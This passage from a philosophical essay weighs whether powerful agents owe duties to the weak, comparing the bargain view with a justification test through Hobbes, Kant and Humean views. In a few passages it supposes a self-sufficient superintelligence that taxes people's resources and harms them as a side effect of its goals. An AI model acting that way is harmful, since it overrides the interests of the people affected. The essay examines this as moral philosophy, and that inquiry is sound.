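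He also considers a self-sufficient system that doesn't want anything people own but harms them as a side effect of pursuing its goals. He suggests that people might offer it something in return for doing less harm, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find something it would accept. But since the system wants nothing they have, it may refuse every offer, no matter how desperate they are.

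Thompson's model is still useful because it shows that an agent can be powerful and indifferent to people without having a reason to destroy them. But it describes only what the system would do and doesn't address what it would owe people. People get nothing in return for the tax and would be better off if the system didn't exist, so the arrangement isn't mutually advantageous. On the bargain view, the system would therefore wrong nobody by taking everything. A shepherd may shear his sheep instead of slaughtering them only because he wants wool next year, and the system may likewise limit itself to a tax only so that it can keep collecting it.

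### Being bound and being moved

Under the justification test, Big's power makes no difference. His principle is that a strong man may burn a weaker one alive for his own pleasure. Unless Big is a fanatic, he would not accept this principle if he were the one being burned. Even if he would, Little can reasonably reject it, because Little would die in agony, while Big would lose only some pleasure by sparing him. Little could make the same objection to an omnipotent being. The being might answer, as Hobbes's God answers Job, that nobody can resist it. That would explain why Little can't escape, but it would not justify burning him.

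Philosophers disagree about whether this gives Big himself a reason to stop. Kantians think it does, because they hold that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to principles that other rational agents could accept. On this view, Big is irrational as well as cruel, whatever he wants.

Hobbes's God has no obligations because nobody can resist him. Kant also exempts God, but his reason is that "ought" does not apply to a perfectly good will, which already wills whatever morality requires. Big may be as hard to resist as Hobbes's God, but he still wants to burn Little, so Kant would not exempt him.

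However, Kant's argument about the self-reliant man depends on the man sometimes wanting help, and Gewirth's argument works best against people who complain when others threaten their freedom. An agent that was completely safe and self-sufficient might never want help or complain about anyone, so both arguments seem weakest against the agent we have most reason to fear.

A Kantian could argue instead from Big's reasons for acting. If Big thinks he has a reason to seek happiness because it is worth having, he should admit that Little's happiness is worth having too. But Big could reply that he just wants his own happiness and makes no claim about its value. The Kantian then has to show that if Big treats his own desires as reasons, he is committed to caring about other people's desires, which Humeans deny.

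Humeans think that a person's reasons depend on what he wants, or on what he would want if he were better informed and thought clearly. On this view, if Big wants only his own happiness, and sparing Little would make him less happy, Big has no reason to spare Little. A Humean can still say that Big is a monster, that he wrongs Little, and that anyone who cares about Little has a reason to stop him. The Humean denies only that Big has overlooked a reason he himself has to spare Little.

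Being bound, or having a duty, is different from being moved to act. Hobbes himself relies on this distinction. He thinks a man is bound as soon as he gives up a right, but that the bond gets its strength from "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture". A debtor who no longer fears his creditor may still owe the money, though he feels no pressure to pay it.

An agent can also be motivated to spare the weak without being obligated to. Thompson's superintelligence leaves people some of their zinc because it wants more next year, and Big might spare Little because his matches are wet. In both cases, the weak are safe for now, but not because anyone is fulfilling a duty to them.

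Kantians and Humeans disagree about a separate question, whether Big has a reason to do his duty. The question hardly arises on the bargain view, because he has a duty only if accepting it serves his own ends. On the justification test, he can have a duty even if he has no selfish reason to do it. If the Humeans are right, he may have no reason at all to do it.

Big's duty matters even if he has no reason to do it. It may well be pointless to mention it to him, but it gives Little a complaint against Big that he would not have against a forest fire. It also matters to a passing sailor who has to decide which of the two men to help. The sailor should help Little even if Big could pay him more, and he doesn't have to convince Big first.

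This makes sense only if Big can understand Little's objection. A forest fire can't understand anything, so it can't wrong anyone. If an artificial system could pursue goals but not assess reasons, we might have to think of it the same way and put the objection to the people who built or released it. If it understood the objection and didn't care, it would be more like Big.

Contractarians complain that the justification test gives selfish people no reason to obey it. The complaint is fair when a selfish man still needs his neighbours, because the bargain view can then give him a reason to obey its rules. But it can't give one to Big, who needs no one's cooperation. Both views may fail to move Big, but the bargain view also implies that he does no wrong to Little.
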